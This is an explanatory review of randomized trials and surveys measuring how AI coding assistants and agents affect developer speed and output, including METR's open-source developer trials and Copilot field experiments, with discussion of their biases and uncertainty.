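- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Others came from METR's staff, their professional networks and social media, so the sample isn't representative of technical workers.
- Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer, but the results differed noticeably.
- METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR suspects that they had learned caution from its early-2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points, but they may also do different work.

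METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of agents' abilities. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

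The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is weak evidence of a sizeable value gain, because nobody had to pay and an employer usually gets most of the benefit when an employee becomes more productive.

Surveys inside AI companies raise similar problems. Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and becoming 50% more productive. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the staff survey in that report was weak evidence about risk. Its objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR suggests that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people using the tools. Managers may know better what the work is worth, but they could also be under pressure to justify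 the cost of the tools.

### Keeping the task the same

Another approach is to stop people from changing their tasks. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

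In the pilot, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Longer code couldn't improve anyone's score, and nobody could switch to an easier project. But the pilot compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI, and it covered a single task whose result a computer can measure. It also didn't let people choose other work, and that choice determines whether a developer's saved time produces something valuable.

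## Trials that found faster work with coding assistants, and their limits

The first randomized trials of coding assistants ran in 2022 and 2023, when models could do very little ordinary programming work alone. If developers worked faster with AI then, one-shotting is an unlikely explanation. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), the leading system on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, resolved 1.96% of the issues in October 2023 and 78.4% by April 2026.

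The tool in the earliest trials was GitHub Copilot, which at that time offered only autocomplete.

### Set tasks against the clock

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022. Each had to write a toy version of an HTTP server, the program that answers web browsers' requests for pages, in JavaScript. It only had to read a request as text and return the right reply. The researchers randomly chose 45 programmers to receive Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 worked without Copilot but could search the web as usual. The task was complete once the code passed twelve tests, which all the programmers could see.

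Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. That is a 55.8% reduction in time, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Finishing in 44% of the time means working about 2.3 times as fast, though the result is often quoted as "55.8% faster".

The completion times suggest that Copilot couldn't one-shot the task, even though it was simple. Peng and colleagues paid $160 to anyone who finished within half an hour and only $20 to anyone who took more than two and a half hours. With that incentive, people with Copilot would hardly have spent 71 minutes on average if it could have written the whole server for them. Ten of the 45 people with Copilot didn't finish.

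Writing a toy server is still a poor stand-in for professional work, which usually means changing a large program that other people wrote. Peng and colleagues accept this, but reply that a standard task allows a precise measurement. They also didn't examine code quality or pay participants for it. Quality matters in a server because attackers can exploit its faults. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), security researchers found weaknesses in 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets that Copilot generated.

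Three of the study's four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study had not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, although GitHub had used it in marketing. Random assignment and automatic timing left the company little room to influence the result once the trial had started. But the company chose the task, and a different task could have given a very different result.

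In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) at Google adapted the same task to be more like their engineers' daily work. In the summer of 2024, they gave 96 Google engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines. The engineers had to add a service that recorded messages from a fictional product, update the tests and get everything to pass. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and one that edited code from a written request.

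Engineers with AI took an average of 96 minutes, compared with 114 for those without it. After adjusting for seniority, hours of daily coding and previous use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%. The interval around this estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the data are just compatible with no saving. A comparison without the adjustments was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

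Google was testing its own tools, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. They explain that the tools weren't available outside the company and that confidentiality made it hard to hire outsiders to run the trial. A separate team recruited the engineers. The trial was also less likely than Peng's to produce a flattering result, because the engineers worked in their usual environment on a task that required reading unfamiliar code.

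Other trials with set tasks have produced estimates between these two. Borg and colleagues describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants, who solved algorithmic problems in Python 42.3% faster with Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than Peng's.

### Ordinary work at three companies

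Field trials can measure what set tasks can't, which is how a coding assistant affects an ordinary week in which developers choose when to use it and spend much of their time on other things. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed three field trials of Copilot with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. Microsoft ran one from September 2022 to April 2023, and the consulting firm Accenture ran another from July to December 2023. Both companies chose at random who could use Copilot. The third took place at an unnamed electronics manufacturer in the autumn of 2023. Everyone there got Copilot within about six weeks, but which teams got it first was random.

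The suggestions were far from reliable. Developers at Microsoft accepted only about a quarter of them.

Many developers with access to Copilot didn't try it. Two weeks after Microsoft's first email, 8.5% of them had signed up, and two reminders the following February raised that to 42.5%. Comparing the two groups directly is therefore misleading, because most of the group with access wasn't using the tool. To account for this, Cui and colleagues divide the difference in the groups' output by the difference in their adoption rates. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, for example, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests. The gap in adoption averaged about 18 percentage points over those weeks, which implies a gain of about 22% for those who adopted the tool. The method assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it.

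Across the three companies, developers who adopted Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests per week, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. This main estimate gives more weight to weeks when the gap in adoption was large. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly above zero. The estimates are imprecise, even with thousands of developers, because output varies so much from week to week. Microsoft developers had completed 0.86 pull requests a week on average, so a 27% gain means about one extra pull request a month.

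Pull request counts are an easy measure of productivity to inflate. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's conventions keep the typical size of a pull request fairly stable. This argument is more convincing for these trials than it would be today, because autocomplete can't open pull requests by itself. Reviewers at Microsoft also approved a larger share of adopters' pull requests, about 10% more than before, so the extra ones don't seem to have been worse.

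At Accenture, adopters compiled their code nearly twice as often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have accepted doubtful suggestions and relied on the compiler to catch the mistakes. This could be a sensible way to use an unreliable tool, since compiling takes little effort, but a compiler misses many kinds of fault.

Several other features of the study weaken the 26% estimate:

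- Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. With cautious assumptions about who had used Copilot, that trial suggests a 39% fall in pull requests, although the estimate is extremely imprecise. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.
- A comparison that tracked developers before and after adoption, without relying on random assignment, found a gain of only 6%. Cui and colleagues consider the randomized estimate more credible, but the two are far apart.
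- The public registry entry, Peng's *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from October 2024, after all three trials had ended. It therefore couldn't commit the researchers to an analysis before they saw the data.

Microsoft's involvement is another concern, since two of the six authors work there. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer replied that the companies designed and ran the trials and the researchers analyzed the data. That separation is only partial, because Microsoft took part in both. However, Accenture and the manufacturer had a reason to want an accurate answer, since the companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot.

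### An assistant that could write the whole answer

In a more recent trial, participants with an AI assistant weren't clearly faster on average, even though the model could one-shot the tasks. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to both tasks on request.

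The difference in average time was small, and if the assistant had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The 35-minute limit may have hidden part of the benefit, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

Screen recordings help explain the result. Only 16 of the 25 people whose recordings were available asked the assistant to write any code. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, and a single question could take six minutes. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the participants into six groups.

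| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

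People who delegated everything were the fastest, and those who kept asking the assistant to find their mistakes were the slowest. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that the approach caused the difference.

Participants took the quiz right after the tasks and could not use AI for it. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, those who had worked with the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The gap was largest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own.

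A developer also needs debugging skills when a model's code fails. If she skips the learning to finish one task sooner, she may take longer to check the model's output on later tasks, or miss its faults. The trial gives some reason to think that a measured time saving on one task can lead to these later problems, but it doesn't establish this, because it tested understanding only once and didn't follow anyone into later work.

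In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was faster. The participants without AI had struggled with ordinary Python details unrelated to Trio, such as how to format text. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details for the main study, and the AI group no longer had a clear speed advantage. Both samples are small, but much of the assistant's value in the pilot seems to have come from supplying routine knowledge that a few written hints could also supply.

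Both authors did this work at Anthropic, which sells coding tools. But the company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a result like this one, and the assistant used a competitor's model.

### The next developer's time

A developer can also save time by leaving work for whoever changes the code next. Borg and colleagues tested for this with 151 participants, nearly all professionals, between October 2024 and January 2025. First, 76 participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. The other 75 were then randomly assigned code written with or without an AI assistant, and each extended one of the finished solutions without using AI.

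Borg and colleagues randomized only the second phase of their study. In the first, people who already liked working with AI used it and the others didn't, because the researchers worried that participants would ignore instructions that went against their habits. The AI users' median time was 30.7% lower than the others'. After adjusting for Java skill, the researchers estimated that habitual AI users took 55.9% less time, with an interval of about 31% to 77%. Both figures could partly reflect other differences between people who choose AI and people who don't.

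In the second phase, developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. The 37-minute difference is uncertain, as its interval runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The quality of the finished code was similar in the two groups, according to an automatic score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

The trial by Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI users had left hidden problems for the next developer, but it could easily have missed them. The researchers had planned for 128 people in this phase and got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many of the times were also imprecise, because nearly half of all participants took breaks and the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with people's own estimates to the nearest half hour.

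The conclusion also depended on the statistical model's starting assumptions. The estimated probability that code from habitual AI users saved time for the next developer was 76% with neutral assumptions and below 40% with pessimistic ones.

All the solutions had passed acceptance tests before anyone else received them, so the trial excluded the assistants' worst failures. It also covered only one further change to a small program. Extra code might become a burden only after many changes, and a few AI users produced a lot of it. The longest solution written without AI added 660 lines, while one participant who pushed the AI as far as possible added 10,788. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large styling library, and that solution received the second-best automatic score in the first phase.

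### An assistant compared with an agent

None of these trials tested a tool that tried to do the whole task. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot with a coding agent, OpenHands. In April and May 2025, 20 students who regularly used Copilot but had never used a coding agent spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order.

The tasks involved fixing bugs, adding features, or collecting and analyzing data from the web. Chen and colleagues took them from benchmarks, choosing ones that existing agents had not solved. The students still produced a correct solution 60% of the time with the agent, compared with 25% with Copilot. A difference that large would be unlikely to occur by chance, even with so few students.

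This is unusually direct evidence that people working with an agent can complete tasks that agents have failed alone. Students often asked the agent to run its code, then described what was wrong with the result. But some successes may have needed no correction, since an agent that failed a task once on a benchmark could pass it on another attempt. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it didn't measure how much either tool helped compared with working by hand.

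The agent reduced the time students spent actively working, but not the total time they took. Among students who solved the task, those using Copilot took an average of 25.1 minutes. Those using the agent took 27.9 minutes, of which they spent 12.5 reading its output and writing instructions. They had no other work to do while the agent ran, so they couldn't use the time it freed. The averages also come from only about five students with Copilot and twelve with the agent, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

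Just over half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and on average they preferred to keep using Copilot. One student complained to the agent that it had created ten files with more than a thousand lines each. Three of the paper's four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. They reported unfavorable findings about its users' experience, which is some reassurance against bias, but the company's researchers also chose the tasks and how to measure effort.

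### Who gained most

Less experienced developers seem to have gained more from early assistants, but the evidence is weaker than many summaries suggest. In Peng's trial, Copilot saved developers about eight minutes less for each additional year of experience, a result that fell just short of statistical significance. At ANZ Bank, people who were less proficient in Python benefited most.

Cui and colleagues could compare developers by tenure and seniority only at Microsoft. They split developers at the median tenure, which was between two and four years. Newer employees completed 39% more pull requests after adopting Copilot, and longer-serving ones completed 13% more. The gain was 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, although commits and builds showed the same pattern. Newer employees were also more likely to try Copilot and to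 keep using it.

Google's trial is sometimes cited for the opposite result, that senior engineers gained more from AI. Paradis and colleagues suggest they may have, but the difference was small enough relative to the noise that chance could easily explain it. The sample also had few beginners, since everyone had worked at Google for at least a year.

The trials' results are more consistent for people who program a lot. Peng's freelancers saved about 12 more minutes for each additional hour they normally coded per day. At Google, engineers who coded for at least five hours a day also seemed to gain more, though the estimate was too imprecise to confirm this. Frequent programmers may gain more because they can judge suggestions faster.

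General experience can help a developer spot bad suggestions, but familiarity with the code can leave less time for an assistant to save. Experienced developers working on something unfamiliar therefore probably have the most to gain. One such developer in Borg's study had been programming for 30 years but hadn't used Java for 15, and said that experience was important for spotting poor code and dead ends in the AI's suggestions.

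Length of service at Microsoft doesn't separate programming experience from familiarity with the company's code, because a new employee can be an experienced programmer. The larger gains for newer employees might therefore come from inexperience, unfamiliarity or both. METR's early 2025 trial found a 19% slowdown among experienced developers working on code they knew well, which fits the idea that assistants save less time on familiar code.

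### How far the results agree

| Trial | Participants | What chance decided | Work | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Who got Copilot | One set task | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Who was offered Copilot, or when | Their own work | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Who used AI features | One set task | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
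| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Who got a chat assistant | Two set tasks | No clear difference in time | p = 0.39 |
| Borg and colleagues, second phase | 75 developers | Whose code they extended | One set task, without AI | 37 minutes less | 90 less to 38 more |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 students | Order of the two tools | Set tasks | 60% correct with the agent, 25% with Copilot | p = 0.02 |

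The results from Google and from Cui and colleagues are almost the same size when converted to the same units. Someone who needs 21% less time per task, as in Google's trial, can do about 27% more tasks in an hour. By the same conversion, Peng's result implies 126% more tasks an hour, and even the low end of its confidence interval implies 27% more.

The match between the Google result and that of Cui and colleagues could be a coincidence, because Google timed only a coding task and Cui and colleagues counted output over whole weeks. If developers keep coding for the same number of hours, a 21% time saving on each task would produce about 27% more pull requests. But if every pull request also needs time for planning and meetings, the same saving would raise output much less.

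Some trials found no clear effect. In an early laboratory study by Vaithilingam and others, cited by Cui and colleagues, Copilot made no significant difference to completion time. Borg and colleagues describe a trial by Butler and others at a multinational company that found no significant change in records of 51 developers' work, though 84% of the people surveyed reported positive changes in their daily work. A trial this small could have missed a gain as large as the one Cui and colleagues found. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), from Microsoft, describes the results of the controlled experiments as mostly but not uniformly positive.

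It is hard to calculate an average effect across these studies. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, although a typical study used only about five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple claim that holds in every context. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* attributes the contrast between Peng's gain and METR's slowdown to task complexity. That is plausible, but the two trials also differed in their tools, participants and how well the participants knew the code, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

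Users' own estimates aren't conclusive either, because they may reflect what people expected from the tool more than what happened. Copilot users in Peng's trial estimated, on average, that they had become 35% more productive, which was less than the measured gain. The group without Copilot gave the same average estimate of its effect after watching a one-minute demonstration.

### The shrinking control group

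As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people who will work without them. Microsoft ended its trial early in April 2023 because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25%, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Such cheating makes the two groups more alike, which hides part of any real effect.

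By February 2026, METR had found that a growing number of developers were refusing to join its newer trial because they didn't want to work without AI. These refusals, like the tasks that participants held back, probably made the trial understate AI's benefit.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing two AI tools, as Chen and colleagues did, or by keeping the trial short. A team that includes Stanford researchers took the second approach in July and August 2026. Its registry entry, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, describes a one-day experiment at a large IT services company based in India, with two three-and-a-half-hour blocks of seven programming tasks each. The experiment is meant to identify which skills make a developer effective once AI has made it easier to write code.

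## The METR trials of experienced open-source developers

Most trials that found AI sped up work either gave everyone a set task or counted pull requests. METR wanted to time developers on their own work without letting AI change what that work was. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time.

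### How the first trial worked

The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for merging changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work the project needed, breaking larger jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then determined whether they could use AI on it. Because the tasks were defined before the draw, extra lines of code or pull requests couldn't inflate the result.

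On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, which has a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best coding models of early 2025. On the other tasks, they had to switch off even AI autocomplete but could still use search engines. They reported their active working time on each task, including time spent on changes reviewers requested, and usually recorded their screens.

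Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. Because the equation uses logarithms, AI multiplies the time by e^β instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. The estimate of e^β was 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. In other words, AI made tasks take 19% longer, and the data are compatible with anything from 2% to 39%.

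The equation includes the forecast to correct for chance differences in difficulty between the two randomly assigned groups of tasks. Developers had expected the AI tasks to take 116 minutes without AI and the others 106, so the AI tasks seem to have been slightly harder. Without the correction, tasks with AI took 34% longer.

### Felt speed and timed speed

The table converts each forecast or estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes by hand.

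| Source | Change in time with AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The 88 outside experts knew the trial's design and which projects were in it, and METR offered to pay them more for more accurate forecasts. Their forecasts were still less accurate than the developers' forecasts.

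The developers' own error is more surprising because they had just done the work. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for speed. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some may have accepted slower work because it was less tiring, but Becker and colleagues received mixed reports about effort and consider this explanation unresolved.

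The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). They also ranked the tasks roughly correctly by how much AI would help, but they were too optimistic about all of them. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the saving they expected shrank.

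This matters for the argument that an unreliable model can save time. A developer who is free to ignore a tool should lose little by having it, provided she notices when it wastes her time. The developers in the trial had that freedom, but on average they came away believing the tool had saved them time. After dozens of hours of work, their average estimate of the time saved had fallen only from 24% to 20%.

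The gap is also a reason to be cautious about surveys. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 (METR, 2026). They could be right, since they were different people from the trial's developers and were asked about value rather than time. But many of the trial's developers were losing time without noticing that same month.

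### Where the time went

Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor's AI generated. When they rejected a result, they either tried another prompt or gave up and restored the old code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding it all and writing the solution by hand.

Accepted code needed work too. All of the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters read every line of it.

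METR's staff and hired labellers recorded what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking. Their screens also showed no activity for somewhat longer. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of the time checking and cleaning up the model's output and about 4% waiting for it. The labellers started with the shortest recordings, so these shares may not hold for longer tasks.

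The models probably finished far fewer than 44% of whole tasks to these projects' standards. The 44% refers to individual pieces of output, and a developer might need many of them for one task and then rewrite much of what she had accepted. A lower completion rate would help explain the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, 13% of the AI time is only about 15 minutes. By the break-even formula, an agent that took 15 minutes of a developer's time per task and finished 44% of tasks would be well worth trying.

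An invented example shows how the same acceptance rate can help one person and hurt another. Suppose a piece of code takes a project's maintainer 10 minutes by hand. Prompting, waiting and checking take 4 minutes, she accepts 44% of results, and each accepted result needs 3 minutes of tidying. Her average is

4 + 0.44 × 3 + 0.56 × 10 = 10.9 minutes

so she loses almost a minute each time. A good programmer who is new to the project might need 20 minutes by hand. With the other numbers unchanged, the newcomer's average is 16.5 minutes, a saving of 3.5. The maintainer would need to accept 57% of results to break even, but the newcomer would need only 24%. (In practice the newcomer would probably take longer to check the code, which would reduce the difference.)

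AI slowed developers in the trial more on the kinds of task they knew best and on those they could do from memory. One who specialized in a small part of a project said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me" there. Another, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change), thought a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI.

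### What the researchers think caused the slowdown

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes, using surveys, interviews, the recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks.

| Verdict | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Likely (5) | Too much optimism about AI; familiarity with the project; large and complex projects; unreliable output; knowledge of the project that nobody had written down |
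| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the trial; an unusual mix of tasks; doing more than the task required; the order of the tasks; who agreed to take part; a preference for easier work over faster work; poor first versions of pull requests; lack of skill with the tools; waiting for output; failure to get the best out of the models |
| Unlikely (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

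METR's researchers warn against relying too much on any one of these conclusions, because the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. For instance, they collected familiarity ratings for only the second half of the tasks.

The fifth likely cause is unwritten knowledge, which also made issues hard for models to one-shot in METR's study of merge decisions. One developer explained that the model lacked the context to keep a particular line needed for compatibility with old data. The maintainers had that context but found this sort of thing very hard to explain in a prompt. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place.

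A participant who maintains jsdom, a partial web browser written in JavaScript, has given a detailed account of the trial. The maintainer asked the agent to write many similar tests, but it kept failing to match the style of the surrounding tests, so the maintainer had to correct it and refine the prompt repeatedly. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong again. The job took more than four hours instead of the expected one hour. When the maintainer asked for code that followed a published web standard, one model kept adding a constant that the standard doesn't contain.

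The maintainer found getting the agent to do repetitive work like a game, more fun than writing similar code over and over but probably no faster. On tasks without AI, the only thing to do was write code in a familiar project. The maintainer also considered whether bad luck explained the result, since the two worst overruns both happened on tasks with AI. But there had been large errors in the time estimates, in both directions, on both kinds of task, which is why the trial needed so many tasks.

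### Objections to the first trial

The trial had only 16 developers. Randomizing by task makes up for some of this, and 12 of the 16 were slower with AI. Other reasonable ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown. But the confidence interval treats the 246 tasks as independent observations, so it doesn't account for how much another group of developers might differ.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* tries to estimate the extra uncertainty in generalizing from METR's trial to other people and projects. It treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run, and assumes that their results would vary about as much as those of repeated trials in medicine and economics. The estimate for METR's own developers hardly changes, but the probability that AI slowed developers down on average across all such trials is only 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions.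 If results vary as much as they did in one set of economics trials, the average effect could be anything from 55% less time to 193% more. With a set of medical trials and stronger assumptions, the range narrows to about 29% less to 70% more.

Much of the answer therefore comes from the assumptions, because a single trial can't show how much results vary between trials. The conclusion that the 19% slowdown may not apply elsewhere is still sound, and Becker and colleagues agree. They write that their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

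Critics have also blamed the slowdown on inexperience with Cursor. Although 93% of the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR's training consisted of a 30-minute call and occasional tips. Becker and colleagues reply that developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI didn't change the result much, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use.

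The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI. Cursor may take a long time to learn well, but one person's result is weak evidence. The developer could also have become worse at working without AI, which would produce the same result. The reply therefore rules out a quick fix, such as a better training session, more convincingly than it rules out a benefit from months of practice.

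The choice of tasks is harder to rule out as an influence on the result. Developers said their tasks were ordinary but on the small side because of the two-hour guideline. The trial also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Small, clearly defined tasks should suit a model, but they also suit an expert, so Becker and colleagues can't tell in which direction the choice of tasks shifted the result.

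There is little sign that developers abandoned tasks selectively after the coin toss, for example by skipping long ones they had to do without AI. They failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and the developers who finished everything were 21% slower with AI. They deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, usually because the work turned out to be too hard or no longer mattered.

Developers may also have misreported their working times, but where recordings were available too, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. When the trial ended, 27 pull requests hadn't been reviewed, so METR had to estimate how long later changes would take. Even when it assumed an extra hour of work for every unreviewed task done without AI and none for those done with it, AI still made tasks take 14% longer.

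Developers may have done more on each task when they had AI, but there is little evidence that this explains the slowdown. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast task time with AI, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.16). Developers who reported doing more than the task required had a smaller slowdown than the others, but we would expect a larger one if extra work were the cause.

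Some developers said being in a trial had led them to use AI when it didn't help. Those who said they had experimented with AI, or used it as much as possible, were slower than those who said they had used it normally, but the difference wasn't clear. The developers worked on one task at a time with an interactive agent, and the models typically generated only a few thousand tokens (word fragments). The trial can't show what the developers could have done by having several agents attempt a task and keeping the best result. The jsdom maintainer thinks it would have been more promising to give all the AI tasks to separate agents at once, with detailed instructions.

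None of these objections gives a good reason to think that the 16 developers really saved time, but they do limit the result to people who know a large project well and use the tools of early 2025. When Becker and colleagues revised the paper, they added the concern that developers who rely heavily on AI might have been less willing to take part, which became the main problem in the next trial.

### The second trial

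METR started a new trial with later tools in August 2025, when many developers had already switched to more capable agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, but it now paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

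In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

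The returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI, which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. The confidence intervals for both groups in the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The 19% is an average for all 16 original developers, and the ten who came back may have differed from the six who didn't, so the first two rows aren't a reliable before-and-after comparison. One of the original developers was torn about the invitation to return, wanting to help but also saying "I really like using AI!"

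The new developers' result doesn't fit well with the explanation that AI slowed people down in the first trial largely because their projects were big and mature. If that were right, recruits from smaller and newer projects should have gained more than the returning developers, but they seem to have gained less. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference could be chance, and the two groups may also have withheld different kinds of tasks from the study.

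### Which way the biases push

The most serious problem was that developers who expected a lot from AI did not take part. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen. The lower pay probably made this worse, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

Developers who did join could hold back tasks, and 30% to 50% said they had. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

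Withholding tasks from a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from ten hours to seven and a half, a saving of 25%. If she withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only six tasks, which take six hours by hand and five and a half with AI. The measured saving is about 8%, even if every task is timed correctly and fairly randomized.

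METR reports several smaller problems as well. Their directions below are partly inference, because METR doesn't give one for each.

| Problem | Effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users refuse to take part | Too small |
| Developers withhold tasks that suit AI | Too small |
| Lower pay leads to more refusals and withheld tasks | Too small |
| Developers don't finish some tasks they have to do by hand | Probably too small, if these would have taken the longest |
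| Developers work on something else while an agent runs | Too small if they count the waiting time as work |
| Finished work differs in quality with and without AI | Too small if the AI version is better, too large if it is worse |
| Developers choose different kinds of task because they have AI | Unclear for time, and the time saved may not reflect the value gained |

In the first trial, unfinished tasks were evenly balanced between those done with and without AI. In the second, one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Task time was also harder to measure when developers did other work while an agent ran. Counting the wait hides much of the benefit, but leaving it out can miss the time lost switching between jobs.

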